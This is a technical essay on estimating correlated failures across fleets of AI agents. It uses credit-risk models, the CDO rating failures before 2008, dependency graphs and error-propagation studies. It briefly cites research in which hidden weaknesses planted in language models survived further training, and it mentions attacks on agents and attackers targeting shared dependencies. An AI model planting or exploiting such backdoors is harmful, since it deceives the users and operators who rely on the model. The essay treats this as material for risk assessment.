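*X* = √*r* × *Y* + √(1 − *r*) × *Z*.

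*Y* is the common factor and has the same value for every agent in a given month. *Z* is the agent's own luck. Both are standard normal and independent of each other, and the weights keep the standard deviation of *X* at 1. Two agents have only *Y* in common, so the correlation between their hidden variables, called the latent correlation, is *r*.

Now suppose *Y* is known for a particular month. An agent fails if its own luck *Z* is below (*c* − √*r* × *Y*)/√(1 − *r*), which has the probability

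*p*(*Y*) = N[(*c* − √*r* × *Y*)/√(1 − *r*)],

where N gives the chance that a standard normal variable is below the number in brackets. Once *Y* is fixed, the agents fail independently, so in a large fleet the share that fails is very close to *p*(*Y*). Luck averages out across the agents and the common factor does not.

In the worst month in 1,000, *Y* is −3.090. With *r* at 0.2, the number in brackets is then (−2.326 + 0.447 × 3.090)/0.894 = −1.056, so *p*(*Y*) is 14.6% and about 146 agents fail. In an equally rare month, about 21 agents in the independent fleet fail.

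| How bad the month is | Failures with latent correlation 0.2 | Failures if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | 10 |
| Worst in 10 | 25 | 14 |
| Worst in 100 | 75 | 18 |
| Worst in 1,000 | 146 | 21 |

Both fleets average ten failures a month. With the common factor, about seven months in ten have fewer than ten failures, and a few months with far more bring the average up to ten.

A bell curve is also a poor fit for the total. Vasicek gives the example of a large portfolio in which each loan has a 1% chance of default and the latent correlation is 0.4. To cover losses with 99.9% probability, the lender needs enough capital for a loss 11.0 standard deviations above the mean, whereas 3.1 would be enough if losses followed a bell curve. If the latent correlation is above 0.5, the distribution becomes U-shaped, so the most likely outcomes are that almost no loans default or almost all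 do.

The model also lets an assessor add ratings again, if each agent is rated by its chance of failure in the same very bad month instead of its average chance. In the worst month in 1,000, a 1% agent has a 14.6% chance of failure and a 0.1% agent has a 2.8% chance. In a fleet with 500 of each, about 73 + 14 = 87 agents would fail that month. This method lets the Basel II rules set capital for credit risk loan by loan. It requires a large fleet in which no agent dominates the losses and only one common factor affects the agents. With two factors, the worst month for some agents may not be the worst for others, so no single month works for all the ratings.

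### Why a latent correlation of 0.2 is a failure correlation of 0.02

If two agents each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month, a latent correlation of 0.2 produces a failure correlation of only 0.024. The probability that both fail in the same month is 0.034%, about 3.4 times the figure for independent agents.

The numbers differ so much because the latent correlation describes the hidden variables over their whole range, while a failure shows only that one of them has fallen below a threshold far below average. When one agent fails, its hidden variable averages −2.67. The other agent's variable then averages 0.2 × −2.67 = −0.53, which is worse than usual but still far above the threshold of −2.326, so the second agent's chance of failing rises from 1% to only 3.4%.

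Confusing the two correlations can produce a large error in the estimated risk. An assessor who measured a failure correlation of 0.024 and entered it in the formula as *r* would expect about 31 failures in the worst month in 1,000 instead of 146.

The failure correlation also depends on how common failures are, so a figure measured on tests may not apply to agents that fail less often. Kohli's nine language models were wrong about a third of the time, with an average failure correlation of 0.39. In a one-factor model, that corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.59. Agents with the same latent correlation and a 1% chance of failure each month would have a failure correlation of about 0.17, and roughly 530 of 1,000 agents would fail in the worst month in 1,000. The figures for agents are more a warning than a forecast, because they assume that whatever makes test questions hard for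 all the models also affects all the agents in the same month.

### What a shared model costs in reserves

Nagaraj and Lee used a one-factor model to calculate the reserves for customer-service agents. In the model, an attack on an agent begins when the agent's hidden variable falls below a threshold, which happens 3% of the time. The correlation between any two agents' hidden variables is 0.55, and the average recoverable loss is $59 per agent. For 256 agents on one base model, the required reserve was $782 per agent, compared with $153 per agent if the agents were independent and $2,245 for a single agent.

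Vasicek's formula explains why the shared-model figure lies between the other two. In the worst 1% of cases, at least 41% of the 256 agents, or about 105, are under attack at once. That number would be about 15 if the attacks were independent and all 256 if they always came together.

Nagaraj and Lee give such a fleet no diversification credit because, they say, its failure correlation is "near one". But the fleet they simulated is less correlated than that. Its latent correlation is 0.55, which means that attacks on two agents have a correlation of only about 0.21. They chose 0.55 for illustration, and nobody has measured the latent correlation for real agents. If it were 0.80, at least 67% of the fleet would be under attack in the worst 1% of cases.

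Another of their tests shows that single-agent assessments can miss this danger entirely. For one set of controls, they checked whether the agent's losses per session stayed within fixed limits. Doubling the attack rate pushed losses past two of the limits, but raising the latent correlation from 0.55 to 0.80 pushed them past none, because the correlation affects only how many agents have losses at the same time, not how much any one agent loses.

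### Mortgage securities before 2008

Models of this kind were used widely, and at great cost, in structured finance, where banks turned pools of loans into new securities. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains how this worked with an example of two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools the bonds and sells two $1 claims on the pool, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first loss, so it pays only if both bonds pay. The senior tranche pays unless both default.

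If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time and the junior 19%, so the bank has made a fairly safe security out of two risky bonds. If the bonds always default together, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either bond. A senior tranche is like a group of backup agents because it fails only when enough of the bonds default, just as the group fails only when enough of the agents fail.

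Banks could also repeat the process by pooling two junior tranches from separate pairs of bonds and dividing the pool again. The new senior tranche fails 3.6% of the time if all the defaults are independent. Coval and colleagues call a security made from loans or bonds a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and one made from the tranches of other CDOs a CDO-squared.

Rating agencies had spent about a century judging the bonds of one company at a time, which did not require knowing whether companies would default together. To rate a tranche, they needed the joint distribution of defaults for the whole pool. Their standard software used versions of the hidden-variable method. The agencies rated tranches on the same scale as company bonds, with AAA as the safest rating. About 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of company bonds.

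Coval and colleagues tested how robust such ratings were by simulating 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half the value of a defaulted bond. The junior tranche of each pool absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool, a middle (mezzanine) tranche absorbed losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche absorbed the rest. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided that pool in the same way. The table gives the resulting ratings, without pluses and minuses, and shows how they change if the correlation setting rises above 0.20 or the default rate rises above 5%. Ratings below BBB count as speculative, or "junk".

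| Tranche | Original assumptions | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 | Default rate 7.5% | Default rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, mezzanine | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC |
| CDO, senior | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A |
| CDO-squared, mezzanine | AAA | B | C | BBB | Too low to rate |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

The second round of pooling magnified the errors. Raising the default rate from 5% to 7.5% would lower the rating of the underlying bonds only slightly, but it would lower the mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared from AAA to BBB. Doubling the correlation setting would lower the same tranche from AAA to junk.

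The ratings were probably even more fragile than these settings suggest. Coval and colleagues describe the 0.20 as a default correlation, but their published results don't fit that. In their simulation, the mezzanine tranche of a CDO suffers a loss 2.07% of the time and the junior tranche 97.5% of the time. A one-factor model reproduces both numbers if the latent correlation is 0.04, the square of 0.20. With a latent correlation of 0.20, the mezzanine figure would be more than 9%. The simulation therefore seems to use 0.20 as the weight on the common factor, √*r* in the formula above. On that reading, the true default correlation is about 0.01 under the original assumptions and about 0.04 when the setting is 0.40, so an error of about 0.03 was enough to turn a AAA security into junk.

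Losses in the real market were severe. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 31% of all the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer debt, including 14% of those it first rated AAA. Of 30 such tranches that the bank Merrill Lynch put together that year, 27 fell from AAA to junk. Many of these securities were in effect CDO-squareds, because their assets were themselves tranches of mortgage pools. By 2006, structured assets backed 55% of CDOs by value, up from 2.6% in 1998.

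Pooling also changed the kind of risk investors held, even where the ratings were accurate. A company bond often defaults for reasons specific to that company. In a large pool those reasons average out, so a senior tranche fails almost only when the whole economy does badly. Two securities can therefore have the same rating and the same chance of default, even though only one of them tends to fail when its owner's other investments do. An AI agent's rating likewise doesn't show whether the agent tends to fail when other agents do.

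### Bad estimates or bad correlations

Correlation may not be the main cause of these losses. In the simulation by Coval and colleagues, doubling the default rate cut the expected payoff of the CDO-squared's mezzanine tranche by half, while tripling the correlation setting cut it by only a quarter. The default estimates for individual loans were also poor. Subprime lending (lending to people with weak credit records) had grown from about $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so there was little history to learn from, and the quality of borrowers was falling.

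Rating agencies also had failings that correcting the correlations would not have prevented. Moody's admitted that a software bug had given AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities. The US Securities and Exchange Commission examined several agencies in 2008 and found that analysts and managers generally understood how their ratings affected profits. One analyst, worried that her firm's model missed half the risk of a deal, wrote that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

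But errors in the estimates for individual loans can roughly cancel across a large pool, as when an agency sets the default rate too low for half the loans and too high for the other half. The errors before 2008 did not cancel because they had a common source. In March 2007, staff at Fitch told an investment firm that their model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for an extended period. House prices affect nearly every mortgage at once, so the wrong assumption made the estimate for each loan too optimistic and also left out the main reason for loans to default together.

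After a crash, it is also hard to tell whether the estimated default rate was wrong or the common factor was unusually bad. Suppose the estimate for a large pool of bonds was 5%, but 11.5% default. In a one-factor model with a latent correlation of 0.2, about one period in ten is at least that bad, so the estimate may well have been right. With a latent correlation of 0.04, only about one period in 100 is that bad, so the estimate looks wrong. The correlation an analyst assumes therefore determines whether the loss counts as evidence against the default estimates for individual bonds.

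Agents' ratings can all be wrong in the same way, particularly if assessors rely on the same tests of the same base model. In the running example, the 1% might be a weighted average of two possibilities, a 90% chance that the true figure is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 5.5%. The expected number of failures is still ten a month. But there is a 10% chance that an average of 55 agents will fail every month, even if the agents fail independently once the true figure is fixed. Buying more agents on the same model does not spread this risk.

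Coval and colleagues recommend a Bayesian approach, which uses a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best guess. They expect far fewer securities would then earn a AAA rating. An assessor of agents could do the same with the failure rate, *β* and the latent correlation. This would give a more pessimistic estimate for the worst month and show how much of the risk comes from not knowing the parameters.

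### What a single factor leaves out

In practice, different pairs of agents share different things. Suppose half of the 1,000 agents use one base model and half use another, and each half is split evenly between the same two cloud regions. Two agents may then share only the model, only the region, both or neither. A single latent correlation replaces these four relationships with an average.

The average may be good enough for estimating the size of the worst losses. Vasicek simulated losses on a real bank's portfolio of 479 loans of very different sizes, using fourteen common factors, and his one-factor formula fitted the extreme losses reasonably well. This shows only that the formula approximates a more detailed model, and actual losses might follow neither. The formula also can't show which agents would fail together, or what the owner would gain by moving 250 of them to another region.

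The shape of the dependence is a separate problem. A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how variables move together, apart from their individual probabilities. An assessor can change the copula while keeping every agent's failure probability at 1%. The one-factor model above uses the Gaussian (normal) copula, in which the connection between two agents fades as events become more extreme. With a latent correlation of 0.2, if one agent has one of its worst 10% of months, the chance that the other does too is 17%. That chance is 3.4% for the worst 1% of months and 0.7% for the worst 0.1%. Such variables have no tail dependence, meaning that the chance approaches zero as the events become more extreme.

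The *t* copula multiplies every agent's hidden variable by the same random amount, so in some months extreme values are more likely for all of them. With the same latent correlation and four degrees of freedom, a common choice, the chance that one agent fails given that another has never falls below about 13%, however extreme the event.

Connections between agents are likely to strengthen under stress, as connections between assets did in the financial crisis. In 2007 and 2008, when owners had to sell mortgage securities quickly, the sales pushed down the prices of related securities, and losses spread to assets that had seemed separate. Similarly, agents that normally use different providers may all switch to the same backup during an outage. Agents that defer to one another more in a crisis also gain a common factor that is weak or absent in normal months.

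The choice among these models can matter as much as the correlation. The three fleets below each have 1,000 agents, a 1% chance of failure per agent and a failure correlation of about 0.1.

| Model | Failures in a month that occurs about once in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Bad-month fleet (random shocks) | 132 |
| One common factor, latent correlation 0.46 | 370 |
| Beta factor of 0.1 | 1,000 |

Touzet and colleagues include copulas among the established tools that analysts could adapt to AI risk, and call for better methods for handling dependencies and extreme losses. But fitting a copula to the extremes requires records of extreme months, and a 1-in-1,000 month occurs only once every 83 years on average. The agents, their models and their shared dependencies would change many times while an owner waited for one.

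## Graphs of shared dependencies

A dependency graph records which agents use which models, clouds and tools. An owner can often look this information up, but a model with one common factor leaves it out. An assessor can use the graph to work out how often agents will fail together. It is the most direct remedy for the weakness of adding ratings, because it lists each shared cause instead of summarising them all in a single correlation.

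The graph has agents on one side and their dependencies, from base models to data sources, on the other. A line, called an edge, connects each agent to each dependency it relies on. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) uses a more general version, in which models, datasets and services can all depend on each other. In the graph of *Recursive Governance*, edges instead show which agents use the output of other agents.

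### From the graph to a joint distribution

Each dependency has a fault probability, and each agent has one for faults of its own, such as a badly written prompt. In the simplest version, these faults are independent of each other, and a fault in a dependency disables every agent that relies on it. An agent therefore works only if it and all its dependencies are free of faults. If its own fault probability is *r* and those of its dependencies are *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and so on, it fails with probability

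1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *q*<sub>2</sub>)…

The same kind of multiplication gives the chance that several agents all work, except that a dependency they share counts only once. Doing this for every group of agents gives the whole joint distribution.

For example, suppose a company has six agents that rely on two base models and one tool.

| Dependency | Chance of a fault per month | Agents that rely on it |
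|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Model B | 1% | 5, 6 |
| Tool | 0.5% | 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Each agent also has a 2% chance per month of failing from its own fault. Agents 1 and 2 don't use the tool, so each fails with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 2.98%. For each of the other four, the probability is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 = 3.47%. Adding all six probabilities gives an expected 0.198 failures a month, whether or not the failures are independent.

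To find the chance that four or more agents fail in the same month, an assessor can go through the possible faults in the dependencies:

- Model A has a fault in 1% of months, and agents 1 to 4 fail.
- Model A works but the tool has a fault in 0.99 × 0.5% = 0.495% of months, and agents 3 to 6 fail.
- If only model B has a fault, agents 5 and 6 fail, and at least two of the others must have faults of their own. This adds about 0.002%.
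- If all three dependencies work, at least four agents must have faults of their own. This adds about 0.0002%.

The total is about 1.5%, or one month in 67. If the agents had the same individual probabilities but failed independently, it would be about 0.0017%, or one month in 59,000.

| Agents that fail in a month | With the shared dependencies | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 81.7% |
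| 1 | 10.6% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| 4 or more | 1.5% | 0.0017% |

The graph also gives each pair of agents its own failure correlation. The correlation is 0.42 for agents 3 and 4, which share a model and the tool; 0.33 for agents 1 and 2, which share only a model; and 0.14 for agents 3 and 5, which share only the tool. Agents 1 and 5 share nothing, so their correlation is zero.

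If each dependency is either working or faulty, three dependencies have eight possible combinations, few enough to check by hand, and twenty have about a million. For larger graphs, a computer can draw random faults many thousands of times and count how many agents fail each time.

### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Safety engineers have long used a similar method called fault tree analysis. As Touzet and colleagues describe it, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND and OR gates. The smallest combinations of faults that are enough to cause the event are called minimal cut sets.

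If the event is that four or more of the six agents fail, there are 23 minimal cut sets. Model A and the tool each form a cut set alone, so each is a single point of failure. Another six combine a failure of model B with individual faults in two of agents 1 to 4. The remaining 15 each consist of individual faults in four of the six agents.

The probabilities of the 23 cut sets add up to 1.503%, slightly more than the exact figure of 1.498%. If the graph is correct, the sum is never less than the event's true probability, because the event cannot happen unless at least one cut set occurs. Touzet and colleagues reject methods that add up the failure probabilities of individual parts, since safety depends on the whole system. Their objection does not apply to this sum, because each cut set is enough on its own to cause the event.

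A Bayesian network is a more flexible kind of graph, in which each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. The six-agent graph is a simple Bayesian network in which a fault in a dependency always disables the agent. With a different table, an agent might fail in only 30% of the months when its model has a fault.

The company can also use a Bayesian network to reason from failures back to their causes. If agent 1 fails, there is a 34% chance that model A has a fault. If agents 1 and 2 both fail, the chance is 96%, so the company has good reason to stop agents 3 and 4 before they do damage.

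Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that such methods suit AI. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers. An AI system may also fail in ways that nobody has anticipated. A dependency graph avoids the first problem by treating a whole model as one component, but the model's fault probability still has to include unanticipated faults.

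### What the graph offers that a sum cannot

An owner can use the graph to rank dependencies by the harm their loss would cause. The ranking depends on which harm matters.

| Dependency | Expected agent failures per month from its faults | Chance that four or more agents fail if it never had a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.04 | 0.5% |
| Tool | 0.02 | 1.0% |
| Model B | 0.02 | 1.5% |

The tool and model B cause the same expected number of failures. But making the tool perfectly reliable would reduce the chance of losing four or more agents by a third, while doing the same for model B would hardly change it. A company that looked only at expected failures would consider the two equally important.

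If the company wants to rely less on model A, the owner can also test the effect of moving one or two agents to other models before making the change.

| Change | Expected failures | Three or more fail | Four or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.198 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Agents 1 and 2 move to model B | 0.198 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Only agent 1 moves to model B | 0.198 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Agents 1 and 2 move to a new model C, also with a 1% fault probability | 0.198 | 0.8% | 0.5% |

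Moving both agents to model B achieves nothing, because model B then serves four agents and model A serves two. Moving only agent 1 makes it much less likely that four or more agents fail, but more likely that three or more do. Adding a third model lowers both probabilities, although the tool still disables four agents in 0.5% of months. Each agent relies on one model with a 1% fault probability under all of these plans, so the six ratings are the same.

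### Maps of real dependencies

A company can draw the first edges from its own contracts and configuration files. For agents sold as products, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used examples as of the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The index has 45 fields per agent, and the researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries.

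Edges to tools may be easier to collect. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, where a program called a server gives the agent access to an outside service. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) treats each server as a dependency and examines where applications declare the servers they use. An owner could read many edges from these declarations, but they may not show every shared dependency, because two agents could reach the same outside service through different servers.

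The largest map covers organisations instead of agents. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs about 36 model providers, then used a language model to extract relationships from them. After filtering, the map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 edges, dated from November 2022 to October 2026. The researchers tried to check 50 relationships against their sources. They confirmed 45, found one error and could not check the other four.

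The map shows a concentrated industry. Among companies with established ties, the most connected tenth account for about 80% of all ties. Although 740 companies have ties involving chips and computing power, those ties are as concentrated as if 18 companies shared them equally. However, Cen and colleagues count reported relationships, which are weak evidence of how much one company relies on another. About 80% of the edges come from a single document, and coverage is best near the 36 companies where the search began.

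Which company is most important also depends on the measure. Google has the most ties, but the chip manufacturer TSMC ranks first when suppliers are measured by how far upstream they are. A halt at TSMC would mainly delay new chips, while a failure at a cloud provider could stop agents within minutes. A graph for monthly failures therefore needs edges for what agents use while they run, whereas a map of the whole industry includes many other edges.

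*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traces how models depend on each other through training. It records 2,778 dependencies between 1,161 models, datasets, websites and other items, collected by hand from the technical documents of 15 model families. Some of these items are nine steps away from the finished model. Every family except Mistral 7B depended on closed models, which their developers do not release for download. This includes the families whose developers describe them as fully open.

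Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, automated the search for a model's dependencies after spending many hours on one model without completing its graph. Their system found 1,060 dependencies for four model releases, and another AI model confirmed each one against its sources. In a count that also included related models, 75% to 82% of each release's dependencies came from outside the organisation that built the release.

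### Missing edges

These maps also show that dependencies are easy to miss. The main paper on DR Tulu, a research model, says that OpenAI models generated its training data, but Adhikesaven and colleagues found that some of the data came from another tool, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. The developers of Olmo 3 avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of their licence, but Hong and colleagues found text rewritten by Llama several steps back in the history of the training data. Even the models' developers did not know about some of the dependencies that Adhikesaven and colleagues found.

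An owner who records only the base model of each agent would miss most of these links. Only 28 of the 1,654 dependencies in the wider count involved one model starting from another's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In 350, a model or dataset helped produce or filter training data.

A link through training can pass on faults. According to Hong and colleagues, an early version of Claude 4 was accidentally trained on false statements generated by Claude 3 and then repeated them. They also cite research in which hidden weaknesses planted in Qwen and Llama models survived further training. But the maps do not show how often a fault passes along such a link.

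Links through training also differ from links to a running service. If Anthropic shut down Claude Sonnet 3.7, DR Tulu would still work. A carefully built graph therefore has separate entries for each model's outages and its flaws, because they affect different agents.

In the six-agent example, suppose models A and B both learned from the outputs of an older model, which is the source of half of each model's faults. Each model still has a 1% chance of a fault, so every agent's rating stays the same, and the chance that four or more agents fail remains about 1.5%. But one inherited flaw can now disable both models, so the chance that all six agents fail rises from 0.016% to 0.51%. A graph that omits the older model would understate that chance by a factor of more than 30.

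More edges are missing from the maps of secretive developers' models, because those developers disclose fewer dependencies. The map of Olmo 3, an unusually well-documented model, has 681 items, while the map of Claude 4 has 56. Adhikesaven and colleagues warn that a model may seem to have few dependencies only because its developer published little. An owner who picks the models with the fewest known connections could therefore end up favouring the least documented ones.

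An agent's supplier may itself depend on other suppliers. Cen and colleagues record, for example, that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients need a larger one, and that OpenAI offers its models through Google's cloud. A company that buys one agent from IBM and another from OpenAI may therefore have two suppliers but depend on one model. Adding another layer to the graph shows this shared dependency, but only if the owner knows about the arrangement.

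Agents sometimes fail together even though they have no known component in common. Reed and colleagues expect that agents from different companies may settle on similar strategies if they learned from overlapping data. Different providers' models also make many of the same mistakes on tests. The graph would show such agents as independent unless they shared some other dependency.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested pairs of agents to see how often both failed to meet their requirements. It reports odds ratios, which divide the odds that one agent fails when the other fails by the odds that it fails when the other succeeds, so a ratio of 1 means that the failures are unrelated. The weakest association, between agents that used models from different vendors, worked in parallel and never saw each other's output, still had an odds ratio of about 18.5. In the six-agent example, the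 ratio is about 26 for agents 1 and 2, which share a model, and exactly 1 for agents 1 and 5, which share nothing. The comparison is rough because failure rates differ, but it suggests that a missing edge in the graph is a poor reason to assume that two agents fail independently.

An assessor could add an entry for whatever makes a task hard for every model. But no inventory lists this factor, so the assessor would have to estimate its effect from joint failures. Like the common-factor models, the graph would then need data on events that rarely happen.

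### Edges that are too strong

The simple graph can also overstate the risk, because it assumes that a fault in a dependency disables every agent that relies on it. A flaw in a model may affect only certain requests, and an agent may have a backup.

Suppose each of the six agents has its own backup for every shared dependency, and each backup works half the time, independently of the others. The expected number of failures then falls by only about 20%, from 0.198 to 0.159. The chance that four or more agents fail falls by more than 90%, from 1.5% to 0.12%, because several backups now have to fail in the same month.

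This large improvement depends on the backups being independent. If all the backups for a faulty dependency work or fail together, as they might if one overloaded provider supplies them all, the chance is about 0.75%. The backups need their own edges in the graph, because an owner who leaves those edges out could overestimate the protection the backups give.

A Bayesian network can represent partial faults and backups, but it then has more numbers to estimate. The simple version of the six-agent example has nine fault probabilities. The version with backups also needs a probability for each of the ten edges and some way of describing which backups fail together.

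### Guessed probabilities and useful rankings

Few owners know how often a base model will have a fault that disables their agents. Touzet and colleagues suggest asking experts for estimates when data are missing. Training the experts to estimate probabilities and collecting their answers anonymously over several rounds can reduce bias, but they still tend to overweight recent and vivid failures. As with the common-factor models, an assessor can use ranges instead of single guesses. In the six-agent example, if model A's fault probability is between 0.1% and 10%, the chance that four or more agents fail is between 0.6% and 10.5%.

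Touzet and colleagues also point out that the structure of a Bayesian network is a strong assumption that is hard to validate. Using a range of fault probabilities doesn't reveal a dependency that was left out of the graph.

Deliberate attacks are particularly hard to describe with a fixed fault probability. Nagaraj and Lee treat an accidental bad update as a random shock, which the graph can represent. But attackers favour widely used dependencies, so an owner who moves agents to model B may also have to raise model B's fault probability.

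Even so, a rough graph can rank some exposures. If model B's true fault probability were 10%, ten times the estimate, its faults would add only about 0.02 percentage points to the chance that four or more agents fail, compared with 0.5 for the tool. The shape of the graph is therefore enough to rank model B last. Model A and the tool each serve four agents, so the shape doesn't show which of them should rank first, and an owner who underestimated the tool's fault probability could put them in the wrong order.

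A missing edge can distort the ranking more than a poor estimate of a fault probability. If model B were model A sold under another name, a single fault would disable all six agents, and the lowest-ranked dependency would be part of the highest-ranked one. An owner with limited time may therefore learn more by asking suppliers what they depend on than by refining the fault probabilities.

No single company can draw the graph for a whole market. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that financial firms cannot see how many others rely on the same model, and that their controls cannot remove the shared risk. It compares the problem to reliance on a few cloud providers, which led the UK to create its Critical Third Parties regime for major suppliers to the financial sector. It predicts that the regime will also cover major AI providers.

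Insurers can also look for dependencies shared across companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that they track their exposure to advanced AI across all their policies and work with model providers to follow how much their customers use AI. An insurer could begin by adding up the cover it has sold to companies that rely on each provider. The totals would show which provider's failure could lead to the most claims, without requiring fault probabilities.

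## Graphs of agents that pass failures on

A map of shared dependencies shows which agents would fail together if a model, cloud region or tool had a fault, but not how one agent's mistakes spread to others. When the manufacturer's forecasting agent misread 10,500 units as 105,000, three other agents acted on the wrong number. The map would show no connection between these four agents if they ran on different models in different clouds.

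A second kind of graph covers this case, with edges that run from agent to agent in the direction that work passes. The owner can use it to find every agent that receives a given agent's output, directly or through others. The direction matters because the forecasting agent's error can reach the agent that books trucks, but a booking error cannot reach the forecast unless another edge leads back.

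### Blocking everything downstream

*Recursive Governance* builds such a graph for the agents of a financial institution. An edge means that one agent uses another's output or calls it as a tool. If an agent fails its validation test, the system blocks every agent downstream of it from running, however many steps away.

The paper's simulation has 17 agents and 15 edges. The agent that executes trades, which has the highest Degree of Autonomy score, fails its test. Two agents use its output directly, one to monitor position limits and the other to calculate exposure to trading partners. Four more depend on those two. The system blocks all six, and the remaining ten keep running.

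The paper proves that the blocked agents are always exactly the descendants of a failed agent. The rule blocks any agent with a failed or blocked ancestor, so tracing the cause back from a blocked agent must end at a failed one. This result follows from the rule's design and doesn't show how errors spread. The simulation doesn't show that the six blocked agents would have failed if they had kept running, or that the other ten were safe. It detected abnormal reasoning in all seven stopped agents, but only because the experimenters had put it there.

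The list of edges also shows how far other failures would reach.

| Agent that fails | Its own score | Descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Trade execution | 35.2 | 6 |
| Credit decisions | 33.8 | 4 |
| Portfolio risk | 31.8 | 4 |
| Capital reporting | 29.0 | 3 |
| Position-limit monitor | 20.0 | 3 |
| Exposure calculator | 18.2 | 1 |
| Document classifier | 16.2 | 2 |

The position-limit monitor is a tier below the capital reporter, but its failure would block just as many agents. A failure of the document classifier would block more agents than a failure of the exposure calculator, even though the exposure calculator has a higher score.

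With blocking, one failure stops seven of the 17 agents, including any that would have noticed the error. If the institution can't work without those seven, blocking them causes an outage. Blocking also starts only after a test has detected the failure, and by then descendants may already have used the bad output.

The graph must not contain loops, because two agents could then each be the other's ancestor. Real agents often form loops, for example when one writes a draft and another sends it back for correction. The paper therefore copies each agent in a loop once per round, with edges that only run forward in time. Two agents that may exchange a draft for up to five rounds become ten nodes. This works only if the software enforces a maximum number of rounds.

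A shared base model appears only in each agent's record, not as an edge in this graph, because no agent's output passes through it to another agent. When the system detects that a provider has released a new version, it suspends each affected agent until the agent passes validation again. If all 17 agents ran on one model, a single update would suspend them all. The system checks for new versions every hour for top-tier agents but only once a week for the lowest tier, so the lowest-tier agents could run on an unvalidated version for days. A flaw present in the model from the start would not trigger a suspension. The system would detect it only as agents failed their tests, and would record one cause as several separate failures.

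### Penalty points and worst inputs

*Recursive Governance* also gives each agent a composite score, which rises when there is trouble upstream:

composite score = own score + 15 × (failed ancestors) + 5 × (blocked ancestors).

After the trading agent fails, the composite score of the agent that formats reports rises from 4.8 to 29.8, because each failed ancestor adds 15 points and each blocked ancestor adds 5, and this agent has one failed and two blocked ancestors. The capital reporter, which is still running, scores 29.0. The composite score shows only how deeply an agent is involved in a failure, so these scores don't mean that formatting reports has become more dangerous than reporting the institution's capital. The 15 and the 5 are the paper's settings, not probabilities or amounts of harm.

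The points also increase with distance from the failure. In a simple chain, the first agent after the failure gains 15 points, the second 20 and the third 25. This would make sense if each step made the error worse, but each agent could also catch the error.

Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, pass on only the worst upstream score. They rate skills, which are reusable procedures that an agent can call, such as a script that reads a file. Each skill has a risk between 0 and 1, and the update rule is

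new risk = (1 − *α*) × own risk + *α* × highest risk among the skills that feed it.

The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the upstream risk counts. The program repeats the calculation until the scores settle, which they always do, even in a graph with loops.

Song and colleagues use the highest risk because one bad input can be enough to spoil the result. Their score therefore doesn't grow with the number of inputs, whereas penalty points grow with every failed or blocked ancestor. Which approach is more accurate depends on how the inputs fail. As with the three agents that must all work to complete an order, the chance that something goes wrong equals the highest individual risk if the inputs always fail together, and is close to the sum of the risks if they fail rarely and independently. Passing on scores therefore requires the same information about joint failures as adding ratings.

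Averaging causes another problem, because good inputs lower a faulty skill's risk score without repairing the skill. With *α* at 0.5, a skill with a risk of 0.9 and inputs at 0.1 ends up at 0.5. The evidence that the method helps is also weak. In simulated household tasks, it raised the success rate from 79.5% to 80.0% with 1,000 skills and from 80.5% to 81.1% with 2,000. Yet Song and colleagues write in their limitations section that it does not improve success in this setup, because the planner ignores the extra checks that the scores trigger.

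An assessor can also measure how agents respond to errors, rather than choosing weights. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran teams of Qwen models on the same questions with and without a planted error. Another model scored how much each agent's input and output changed. From these scores, the researchers estimated how strongly each agent passes errors on, then combined the estimates along every path through the team. In a simplified version with one kind of error, if one agent passes on 80% of an error and the next passes on 50% of what it receives, the two together would pass on 40%.

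The predictions ranked the experimental conditions well by how much the final answer changed, with a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that tried to predict the final change directly. Yu and colleagues stress that their scores describe responses to planted errors, not probabilities of failure. Still, the result suggests that testing single agents can provide some information about a team if the tests include bad input. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent that the method identified as weakest raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval, while the models processed 16% more text.

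### The contagion threshold

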